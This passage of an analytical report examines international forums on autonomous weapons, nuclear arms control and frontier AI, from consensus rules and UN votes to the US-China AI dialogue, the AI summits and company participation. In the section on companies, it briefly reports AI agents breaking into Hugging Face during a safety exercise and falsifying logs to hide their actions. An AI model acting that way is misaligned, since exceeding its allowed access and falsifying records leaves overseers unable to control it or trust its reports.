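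Brazil called the same report a firm foundation for negotiating a binding protocol, so the two governments had accepted the same text for opposite purposes. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus. Consensus here meant that no delegation in the room had objected, and absent states could not object.

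### What governments wanted next

The expert group recommended that the review conference in November endorse the elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. The conference had the power to open negotiations, a date for the decision and a draft text, but the group did not recommend negotiations. A government that wanted them had to propose them itself and persuade all the others to agree.

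At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. It supported a new mandate for the group, so long as the group remained "a forum for discussions". The United States praised the report and asked for more time. Its delegate listed open issues, such as how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new legal review. He wanted a mandate of several years, with more meetings per year and subgroups for legal and technical questions.

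Supporters of a binding treaty considered more discussion pointless and wanted fewer meetings than its opponents did. Austria's delegate said another deliberative mandate would not solve any of the outstanding issues. Brazil called an extension of the existing mandate unacceptable. Panama proposed limiting the group to five days of meetings if governments gave it a similar mandate again.

Some states took positions in between. China hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone. India wanted the group to keep deliberating and opposed any parallel process. France could accept negotiations but would settle for less. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. Singapore's delegate argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using the weapons did not join.

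### What the General Assembly votes revealed

The General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons every year, and a single objector cannot block a resolution. Its First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament, approved the first such resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. The vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour and 5 against.

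The majority in the UN General Assembly has hardly changed, but the requests have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), it called for work to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In its 2026 resolution, it called for the negotiations themselves.

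Some governments changed sides between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 the five opponents were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Israel abstained, and the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. By 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A change of government in Washington may explain part of the American shift. Still, the large majority in 2023 was weak evidence of support for a treaty, because governments can support a request for a report without expecting obligations to follow.

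The votes gave supporters a public list of opponents, which the expert group's consensus report could not provide. Supporters still had no treaty mandate under the weapons convention, because only its parties can grant one, and they decide by consensus.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The talks ran past their last scheduled day, and delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday, 21 November.

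Press accounts of the compromise differ. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the parties opened formal negotiations. Khaama Press reports that they failed to agree to start any, and Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) describes a pledge to hold more discussions.

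The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. This explains some of the confusion. Anews gives the fullest account, quoting both Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the parties will "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group will do this work and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

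Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", although she acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said a legally binding instrument was still possible. Thöni stressed that, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties had agreed to start writing an instrument.

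The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and again spoke of a missed opportunity. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

Both sides have a point. The new mandate changes the group's task from formulating elements to producing an instrument, but the opponents' commitments are the same. If the group's members bargain over the wording of a text that states will later adopt, it will be a negotiating body in substance, whatever verb its mandate uses. Leaving the legal form open does not by itself prevent a binding treaty. The Council of Europe's committee on AI began in 2022 with the same question open, and at its first meeting it unanimously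 recommended a binding treaty.

But the United States had no vote in that committee, whereas here both it and Russia can block any recommendation for a binding protocol. Neither conceded anything on this point in November. A reluctant government can take part in two years of drafting, secure weaker wording in return for its cooperation, and still refuse to make the text binding. Supporters could try to avoid this by making their concessions on wording conditional on a decision about legal form, which the mandate's consensus rule would allow.

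The rule affected more than autonomous weapons. Nakamitsu said that disagreements over procedure had kept the parties from reviewing how states apply the convention, at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties.

### A way round the veto

Supporters have another route under Article 8 of the convention. As Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, now at least 65 parties, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state.

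The numbers are close. By August 2026, according to the campaign, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. That was before delegates weakened the text at the last session. A government that supports negotiations in principle also may not want to force them on the United States and Russia. South Africa, for example, wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against dividing the discussion among several forums. Panama's delegate said Article 8 would be interesting to explore.

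A majority could open such a conference, but it could not make the main military powers attend or accept the result. Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban negotiated it without the nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined the treaty.

### The nuclear weapons ban

In 2016 a UN working group open to all states met in Geneva to discuss nuclear disarmament. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. That August the group adopted its report by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions, and recommended that the General Assembly convene a conference in 2017 to negotiate a ban. The Assembly approved the conference in December. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention.

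The treaty followed the recommendation in less than a year. Its text is clear because its supporters did not have to accommodate states that wanted to keep their nuclear weapons. It prohibits developing, possessing, using or threatening to use such weapons. The treaty entered into force in 2021, as UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* notes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. It therefore binds only states without nuclear weapons, most of which had already promised never to acquire any.

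The nuclear powers had refused to attend before anyone voted, so their absence does not show that the vote drove them away. A consensus rule would have let them block the treaty but given them no reason to disarm. Consensus talks have not done better recently either. In May 2026 the parties to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, who include the United States, Russia and China, again failed to reach consensus at their review conference. If the negotiating states had not accepted a ban without the nuclear powers, there would probably have been no ban.

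Supporters of the nuclear ban expect it to work more slowly, by making nuclear weapons less acceptable. They often point to the landmine treaty of 1997, which governments negotiated outside the weapons convention after its parties had agreed only to restrict mines. Campaigners proposed the same strategy for autonomous weapons after the 2021 conference, hoping that willing states would go first and put pressure on the rest. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but many countries that did join destroyed their stocks of mines. The nuclear ban has had no such effect, because all nuclear weapons belong to states outside it.

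Whether a treaty adopted by majority vote can work without its opponents depends on how much of the dangerous activity takes place in the countries that join.

### Which vetoes matter for frontier AI

On this measure, frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to landmines, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The two governments can prevent an effective limit on training runs by staying out of the treaty, whatever decision rule the talks use.

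A consensus rule gives a veto even to governments whose participation is not essential. Suppose that a limit on training could work only if five particular states accepted it, each with an independent probability of 0.9. The chance that all five accept is 59%. If the other 188 UN members could also block it, and each would accept with a probability of 0.99, the chance of agreement falls to about 9%. These figures are invented and assume that states do not decide in blocs, but they show that under universal consensus most of the risk of failure can come from states the limit does not need.

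Governments could reduce this risk by leaving the decisive veto until ratification. An outvoted developer state can still refuse to join the treaty. A list of states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect would keep the others from being bound while the leading developers remain unrestricted. But a few holdouts on the list could keep the treaty out of force for decades, as has happened with the nuclear test ban.

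The case for voting is stronger in a deliberative body than in a treaty conference. A recommendation binds nobody, so a government that loses the vote gives up little beyond the ability to keep the question off the agenda. The main argument against voting is that developer states, which know the most about their companies' training runs and safety tests, might expect to lose every vote and stay away, as the nuclear powers did in 2016. The other states would then have to write questions about systems they know less well.

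The body could keep developer states participating by treating facts and choices differently. Members could use consensus for statements of fact, such as how much computing power a training run of a given size needs, because agreement between opponents makes such statements more credible. On a disputed choice, such as whether developers must give 30 or 90 days' notice of a run, the report could list both options and name the governments that favour each. Members could then vote only on whether to send the question to a body that can open negotiations. Developer states might object to this vote too, but they would have participated fully in preparing the question.

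Countries without frontier developers also have more leverage than the supporters of the nuclear ban had. They can set conditions for AI services sold in their own markets, and some supply equipment that developers need. The Netherlands, for example, supplies ASML's chip-printing machines. A treaty among such countries could not prohibit a training run in California, but it could make the resulting model harder to sell or future chips harder to obtain. This would work only if they were willing to risk retaliation from the United States or China, and a vote in a UN forum would not show whether they were.

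## Who takes part, and whether they meet in private

The designers of a deliberative body have to choose its members, because a decision rule affects only the governments that attend. They also have to decide how much of the discussion to make public, because what delegates will propose depends partly on who else can hear them. Small groups tend to meet in private and large ones in public, but there are exceptions. The UN Security Council has only 15 members but holds many of its meetings in public, while all parties to the UN's climate convention can bargain in sessions closed to journalists and observers.

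### Three kinds of membership

A universal forum admits every state, as the UN Global Dialogue did in Geneva in 2026. A small group admits only the governments of countries with leading AI developers, and perhaps of countries that supply the chips. A mixed forum admits companies, researchers and campaign groups as well as governments.

| | Universal forum | Small group of leading AI states | Mixed forum |
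|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | High, because every affected government can speak | Low among excluded governments | Depends on who chose the guests |
| Expertise | Uneven; many delegations have no AI specialist | High, if governments can get facts from their companies | Highest, but some of the experts have a stake in the rules |
| Speed | Slow | Fast, unless the members are rivals | Fast for voluntary pledges |
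| States whose consent a treaty needs | Invited, but may stay away or send junior officials | Present by design | Present if the host invites them and they accept |

Smaller groups move faster partly because fewer delegations speak. If each delegation spoke for three minutes on each of the eight questions about notifying training runs, one round would take four hours with ten states and 77 hours with 193, or almost 13 days of six-hour meetings. The expert group on autonomous weapons had only ten days a year. Regional groups can save time by speaking through one delegate, although this hides disagreements within the group.

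Legitimacy also has practical effects, because a government that had no part in preparing a rule has less reason to adopt it. For a limit on AI training, this matters even if the country has no AI developers today, since a company that wants to avoid the limit could build its next data centre there.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed dividing each AI summit into two parts with different membership rules. Governments would qualify for the core part, on the most capable systems, by criteria such as their AI capabilities, their jurisdiction over leading developers or their regulatory frameworks. The host would invite a broader set of countries to the other part, on AI in the public interest. They call these parts Track 1 and Track 2, but the names are unrelated to the diplomatic terms for official and unofficial talks.

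The United States and China would qualify under almost any criteria, but a seat for a country like the Netherlands or Brazil would depend on which criteria are chosen. The core members would also set the agenda for their part of the summits and choose the hosts, so an excluded government could discuss the benefits of AI but would have little say on limits to it. Velasco and colleagues partly address this by recommending regular contact with the UN, which they expect to make the summits more legitimate.

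For a treaty on frontier AI, it should matter most that the United States and China take part. A small group could agree on facts and test ways to check compliance, and a universal forum could then discuss the options. The small group would have to publish enough for other countries to judge its work, which limits how much it could keep secret.

### What closed doors change

The usual argument for private meetings is that a delegate can suggest a concession and withdraw it without anyone at home hearing about it, while in public the delegate has a reason to sound tough.

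The political scientist David Stasavage built a formal model of this argument in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). In his model, citizens send a representative to bargain for them but are unsure whether the representative shares their interests. If the talks are public, the representative can signal loyalty by refusing to compromise, even when a compromise would serve the citizens better, so the talks are more likely to fail. In private, the representative has less reason to posture, but citizens find it harder to catch one who concedes too much.

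A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to take a hard line can be. Suppose 80% of delegates are loyal, and compromise is the right course in half of all talks. Loyal delegates compromise only when it is right, while disloyal ones always compromise. Of every 100 delegates, 60 would then compromise, 40 of them loyal and 20 disloyal. A citizen who sees a delegate compromise will therefore lower the estimated chance that the delegate is loyal from 80% to 67%. A hard line raises it to 100%, because only loyal delegates ever take one.

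If delegates care enough about their reputations, the loyal ones will take a hard line in all talks, and the disloyal ones will copy them to avoid exposure. Because both kinds of delegate then behave the same way, citizens can follow every word without learning whether their own delegate is loyal. The hard line is also the wrong choice in half of all talks.

In private, loyal delegates make the right choice and disloyal ones make the wrong one half the time, so 10% of talks end in a mistake. Secrecy is clearly better in this case. But if compromise were rarely right, say in only one in ten talks, public meetings would be better because they would lead to mistakes in 10% of talks, compared with 18% for private meetings.

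Private meetings also conceal delegates' remarks only from people outside their governments. A foreign ministry reads its delegates' reports whether or not the meeting is private, so privacy cannot protect a delegate from a ministry that wants no concessions. Privacy helps mainly when a government is willing to explore a compromise but fears how its legislature, press or companies would react.

Stasavage discussed the EU's Council of Ministers, where national ministers had long bargained mostly in private. The example illustrates the model but hardly tests it, because nobody can observe the same ministers negotiating the same law both in public and in private.

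Daniel Naurin came closer to a test in *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007). He interviewed lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm and compared confidential and public letters from business lobbyists to the European Commission. If publicity has the civilising effect that Elster described, self-interested arguments should be rarer in the public letters. But Naurin found that lobbyists appealed to the common good in private too, and if anything argued more openly for their own industries in public.

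One plausible reason is that an official in a private exchange wants arguments that would justify a policy to others, so the lobbyist has to supply them. The companies that pay the lobbyist can read a public letter, and they want to see the lobbyist defend their interests. If this is right, Naurin's lobbyists and Stasavage's representatives both face an audience that wants proof of loyalty.

Naurin studied letters from lobbyists, who cannot make concessions on behalf of a state, and the letters show which arguments they used but not what they wanted. His study is therefore evidence about posturing, but not about whether closed meetings produce better agreements. Ulbert and colleagues compared actual negotiations in their case studies and found mixed results on that question.

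The evidence shows that openness does not reliably improve an argument, but it is too thin to justify keeping everything secret. A body on frontier AI could discuss possible concessions in private and publish its evidence, its list of participants and each government's final position. Citizens could then judge what their government accepted without hearing every earlier offer.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

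The smallest forum that includes both leading AI powers is a dialogue between the United States and China on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments established it during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both.

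The two sides differ mainly over what to call the subject. The Americans call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese call it AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the American term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Because the leaders had talked in private, each side could give its own public the account that public wanted to hear.

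Nobody can use the channel until "incident" is defined, and Stan notes that the American text does not define it. VOA asked several experts what the channel would require. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He thought both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

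Someone must also decide who answers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what would happen if one country's AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. He found it unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An unsupported assurance would not be convincing, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The two governments would need to agree in advance on evidence that each can check, such as the agents' logs.

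US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, explained the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The exchange on testing could be the most useful part for a future treaty. If American and Chinese evaluators came to trust the same tests, negotiators would have at least one way to check compliance that both leading powers had tried.

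It is unclear whether the dialogue has properly begun. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations before the September summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* counts these discussions as the first session and names Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as its chairs. But when a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 8 October about the date of the first meeting, its spokesperson referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

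UDN reports that both sides later confirmed 27 November for the next session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as planned for that month, so the promised exchange had apparently not taken place by then. Trump and Xi had, however, discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of that meeting, reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account contains no such pledge, and The Straits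 Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that the White House had not yet published its own account.

This shows a drawback of secrecy that Stasavage's model leaves out. The military pledge may be real, and the leaders may have found it easier to make in private. But the evidence for it is one minister's television interview, so other governments can hardly cite the pledge against either country later.

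The two members also seem to disagree about who else should be involved. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three topics for November. Two were practical: a common way to grade risks, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what consequences for failing to report. The third was placing the discussion in a wider framework where more countries could be heard. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

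If the American position holds, the dialogue's results may never reach a body that can open treaty talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The dialogue has at least continued despite some pressure. The leaders still met three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips on 16 November.

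### The AI summits

The AI summits have had a wider range of participants than the US-China dialogue and have published more. Britain held the first, on the safety of the most capable systems, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and invited companies and researchers as well as governments. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the resulting declaration.

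Later hosts widened the agenda. South Korea added innovation and inclusion in May 2024. France replaced "safety" with "action" in the title of the February 2025 Paris summit and included topics such as work and culture. Just before Paris, Velasco and colleagues feared that such a broad scope would draw the summits into general disputes over technology companies and make cooperation harder. India's summit in February 2026 was about the "impact" of AI and gave more attention to access and development.

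About 60 countries endorsed the final declaration of the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the one in New Delhi. By then the summits' subject had moved so far from limits on developers that a government could sign without accepting any. A growing list of signatures is therefore poor evidence of progress towards a treaty on frontier AI.

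The summit outputs that lasted had people assigned to continue them. The first summit, at Bletchley, commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has since led further editions. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of that summit. Both still exist, under new names that don't include the word "safety".

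In Seoul, 16 companies from several continents, including one from China, promised to publish their frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit, and many did. This is the best example of what a regular meeting can achieve without legal authority, because a company that missed the deadline would have had to explain itself to a known audience. But each company wrote its own framework and could change it later, and nobody could enforce the promise.

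Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland could return the agenda's main focus to the most capable systems, but the following host could change it again. Velasco and colleagues proposed a small permanent staff, a multi-year agenda and cooperation between three successive hosts. Each host would still have final authority over its summit's results, which limits how much continuity these measures could provide. The series also has no parent body that could turn a summit's recommendation into a negotiating mandate.

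### Unofficial dialogues

Experts who do not represent a government can discuss proposals that no official could safely make. The best-known example on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and Western countries meet, mostly in private, and publish a joint statement. Its convenors include Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and later met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

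The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, the scientists wanted governments to prepare jointly for emergencies, with domestic authorities that would register models and agree on warning signs that should trigger action. They also asked for research into how to verify international commitments.

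These statements give rough answers to some of the questions negotiators would face. "No help with weapons of mass destruction" is a clear aim, but it leaves open how much help counts, which test would detect it and what a government must do when a model fails. The participants could agree in part because they did not have to settle such details or bind anyone.

Evidence that governments took up the proposals is mostly indirect. Two months after the Beijing statement, the companies at the Seoul summit promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. These thresholds resemble red lines, but each company could set its own, and researchers and the companies had already discussed similar ones. Some individuals certainly connect the two processes. Bengio signed the scientists' statements and chairs the summits' scientific report, and several Chinese experts helped write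 the memo by Velasco and colleagues.

The clearest political agreement in this field came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI since 2019 in a separate unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, and they may have helped officials find acceptable wording. But both governments already had strong reasons to want human control of their own nuclear forces, so they might have agreed without these talks.

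Chinese commentators close to the state follow such discussions. A Yuyuan Tantian writer consulted central participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue when writing about the November talks. This shows that participants have access, which they need to have any influence, but not that officials changed a position. Better evidence of influence would be a proposal that appears first in an unofficial paper, then in officials' internal documents, and finally in a government's position, with the same unusual details each time. Private dialogues rarely produce such evidence, so they may have more influence than outsiders can prove, or much less than participants believe.

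### When companies are in the room

Companies hold facts that governments often lack. VOA reports that in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. A government that wanted to understand the attack needed records from the companies involved. If such an incident had affected China, an American official on the channel could at first have passed on little more than what those companies had told Washington.

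Companies also have an interest in the rules, often a larger one than their governments have. A company whose income depends on its next model could easily be so biased that, as in the cheap-talk example, its assurances convey nothing. Some companies may favour strict rules, since a leading company might welcome expensive tests that its smaller rivals could not afford. If rival companies disagree about a fact, delegates know what to investigate, but their agreement is less reassuring when they all gain from the same answer.

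Velasco and colleagues would add the leading AI companies to the core of the summits, as members or, if only countries can be members, as observers. Two of the memo's authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably gain a seat. The memo states that authors need not agree with every recommendation, and the argument for including companies does not depend on who makes it. The Seoul summit showed that companies will make public promises when they take part. Membership could also give them a say in what a treaty should require, which goes beyond promises about their own conduct.

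Treating companies as witnesses would be safer. Delegates could send every major developer the same written questions, such as how much computing power its largest training runs used and how far ahead it had planned them. If the answers contained trade secrets, government experts could question the company in a closed session. Delegates would then discuss the options without any company present. The body would publish the questions, the names of those who testified, and a list of any questions that a company refused to answer.

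Naurin's findings suggest that delegates should be careful in interpreting the closed sessions, since a lobbyist who appeals to the common good in private may still be advancing an employer's interests. Delegates should therefore give more weight to records they can check than to a company's account of its motives.

Companies could still lobby their governments before the meeting, and a delegate might arrive with a position that a developer had largely written. Excluding companies from the discussion would not prevent this. Published answers would at least let other delegations check the facts behind that position against what the same company had told the body.

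## Why deliberative forums stall or lose influence

Governments can give a forum suitable members and sensible rules and still get nothing from it that negotiators use. Some forums deadlock because their members cannot agree on anything to recommend. Others meet with neglect, when the members agree but the body that receives their report does nothing with it.

Deadlock is visible in a forum's own documents. The members meet but adopt only procedural reports, or cannot even adopt an agenda. Neglect takes longer to recognise. The receiving body welcomes the forum's report without deciding anything, and a few years later governments ask another group to study the same question. Better procedures inside the forum might end a deadlock, but they would not prevent neglect by the receiving body.

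### The record of the Disarmament Commission

The UN Disarmament Commission, which governments created in 1978 for deliberation among all UN members, has suffered mostly from deadlock, though it began fairly well. Its chair said in 2023 that it had agreed on seven sets of recommendations during the Cold War (United Nations, *Many Speakers Voice Concern over Increase in Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Rhetoric*, 2023). It agreed on more in the 1990s, ending with guidelines on conventional arms control in 1999.

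After that, according to UNODA, members agreed on nothing substantial until 2017, when they adopted recommendations on confidence-building measures for conventional weapons. In 2023 they adopted recommendations on openness about activities in outer space.

Members of the UN Disarmament Commission postponed its 2004 session and could not agree on an agenda for 2005, according to *Disarmament Commission 2005*, a page by Reaching Critical Will, a peace group that follows UN disarmament meetings. They met in 2006, but American and Iranian delegates quarrelled until the final session. Reaching Critical Will reported that the working group on nuclear disarmament passed 13 papers on to the next year without choosing among them. In 2019 a dispute over American visas for foreign delegates prevented a formal session, and the Commission did not hold one until 2022.

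In 2024 members of the UN Disarmament Commission began a three-year cycle on nuclear disarmament and emerging technologies, including military AI, but they never finished it. *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that on 6 April 2026 the American delegation refused to accept an agenda that included emerging technologies. The delegation said the Commission was the wrong forum for the subject and accused the UN of seeking "centralized governance". It had apparently raised no such objection a year earlier. Brazil, Egypt, South Africa, Russia and Iran supported the agenda, according to Europa Press' *Suspendida la sesión de la Comisión de Desarme de la ONU* (2026), but members suspended the meeting and continued only with informal talks.

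### Why its members stopped agreeing

The Commission's practice of deciding by consensus let one delegation stop the 2026 session, and critics often blame the practice for the body's stalls. But members also decided by consensus in their productive years. The rules allow votes, so supporters of the 2026 agenda could probably have forced one. They may have thought that recommendations on AI would be worth little if the United States had opposed even discussing them.

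Another explanation is that delegates link one subject to another. In 1998 the General Assembly decided that from 2000 the Commission would normally take up two subjects at a time, one of them nuclear disarmament. A delegation could then withhold agreement on the easier subject until it got a concession on the harder one. The agreements stopped just as this arrangement began, which is consistent with the explanation. But linkage does not always prevent a result, since in 2017 and 2023 members agreed on the easier subject even though the nuclear talks had failed. It did more damage in 2026, when the nuclear working group also lost its session because of the dispute over emerging technologies.

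Relations among the great powers explain only part of the Commission's record. It produced recommendations during the Cold War, although at least two of the seven sets, on verification and on confidence-building, date from 1988, when Soviet-American relations were already improving. It agreed on outer space in the second year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine but on nothing in the early 2000s, when relations were better. Hostility may have mattered more in 2026, when the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed (UN News, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026).

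Failure also has few political consequences for members. The Commission has no end date, so when members fail to agree, the General Assembly schedules the next session. Delegates can be open about their lack of concern. In 2013 Pakistan's delegation told the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that it did not understand why the deadlock there was causing "so much discomfort", according to Reaching Critical Will.

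In *Strengthening the Working Methods of the United Nations Disarmament Commission (UNDC)* (2026), France and Germany blame the Commission's problems partly on long cycles and a lack of work between sessions. They propose electing its officers for a whole cycle and shortening the cycle to two years. These changes might help, but members have usually spent three years on each subject since 1993, and that did not stop them from agreeing on the 1999 guidelines.

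Decision by consensus, long cycles and the minor consequences of failure were all present before 1999, so none of them can explain the change by itself. They make it easy for a determined objector to stop the Commission. Whether anyone wants to stop it depends largely on the subject. Both agreements since 1999 concern voluntary confidence-building measures, which require little of any government, while members have agreed on nothing that would restrict nuclear weapons. With only two successes in over 25 years, it is hard to separate the causes further.

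### Agreed reports on nuclear material

The clearest case of neglect is a proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons, mainly plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1993, and two years later the Conference on Disarmament accepted a mandate to negotiate it. The Conference decided to set up a negotiating group in 1998 and again in 2009, but neither decision led to sustained talks.

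The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. Even that year, India blocked consensus on the final text of the nuclear test ban, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly instead.

Members of the Conference on Disarmament apply consensus to procedure as well as substance. They must renew the mandate of each subsidiary body every year, so a government that gave way one year can object the next. A 2022 decision, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, required consensus within each subsidiary body on its report and then again in the full Conference. Members also link subjects. Western governments give priority to the fissile material treaty, Russia and its partners to preventing an arms race in space, and many developing countries to nuclear disarmament. No group wants another's subject to go first.

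Objectors often don't have to identify themselves. Reaching Critical Will reported that in June 2013 members of the Conference on Disarmament took no action on a draft work programme because several delegations understood that there was no consensus on it. The Conference continues to meet, and its annual report for 2025 lists 29 formal plenary meetings in 24 weeks of session.

The General Assembly responded by having experts prepare the negotiation elsewhere. Experts from 25 states met for eight weeks in 2014 and 2015 to make recommendations that could "contribute to but not negotiate" a treaty. Their unanimous report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015), covers the treaty's scope, definitions, verification and institutions, and calls for negotiations in the Conference without further delay. It describes support for each view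 with words such as "most", "some" and "few" but does not name the governments, so negotiators cannot learn from it who objects to what.

A second group of 25 met in 2017 and 2018. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it included India and all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This group also reported by consensus. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Fissile Material Report Points Toward Treaty*, writes that its Canadian chair, Heidi Hulan, endorsed a description of the report as "two inches from a negotiating text". Meyer (2018), in *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report*, was much less impressed. He saw another "menu" of treaty elements that did not narrow the choices, and thought the closed meetings had given members no incentive to compromise.

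Negotiators could have used the report as an outline, since it covered most of what a treaty would need. But the group had not settled the main dispute, over whether a treaty should cover material that states had already produced or only future production. It also wanted more work on how verification would work in practice.

A shorter list of options would have made little difference, because Pakistan opposed the process. It fears that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger stocks, and it had joined neither group. In its Geneva mission's *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, it announced that it would accept no conclusion or recommendation from the second group. Both groups nevertheless addressed their reports to the Conference, where Pakistan has a veto. In the UN General Assembly's *Treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear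 weapons*, governments welcomed the second report and again urged the Conference to begin negotiations immediately. In 2019 three of the Conference's six presidents proposed work programmes, but members agreed to none of them.

Meyer called the group's recommendation wishful thinking. He suggested a negotiation under the General Assembly, like the one that produced the nuclear weapons ban, or talks among the states that have produced the material. But the major producers in both groups had accepted the Conference as the venue, where each of them also has a veto, and a treaty without them would prohibit very little.

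Governments have also neglected some of the Disarmament Commission's agreements. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 180 to 2 to ask the Commission to consider principles for regional agreements on conventional arms. India voted against the request, and its delegate pointed out that the Commission had already reached consensus on this subject in 1993, 1999 and 2017, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). India also had its own reason to object, since Pakistan was a sponsor and the text mentioned South Asia.

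### Three forest forums and no convention

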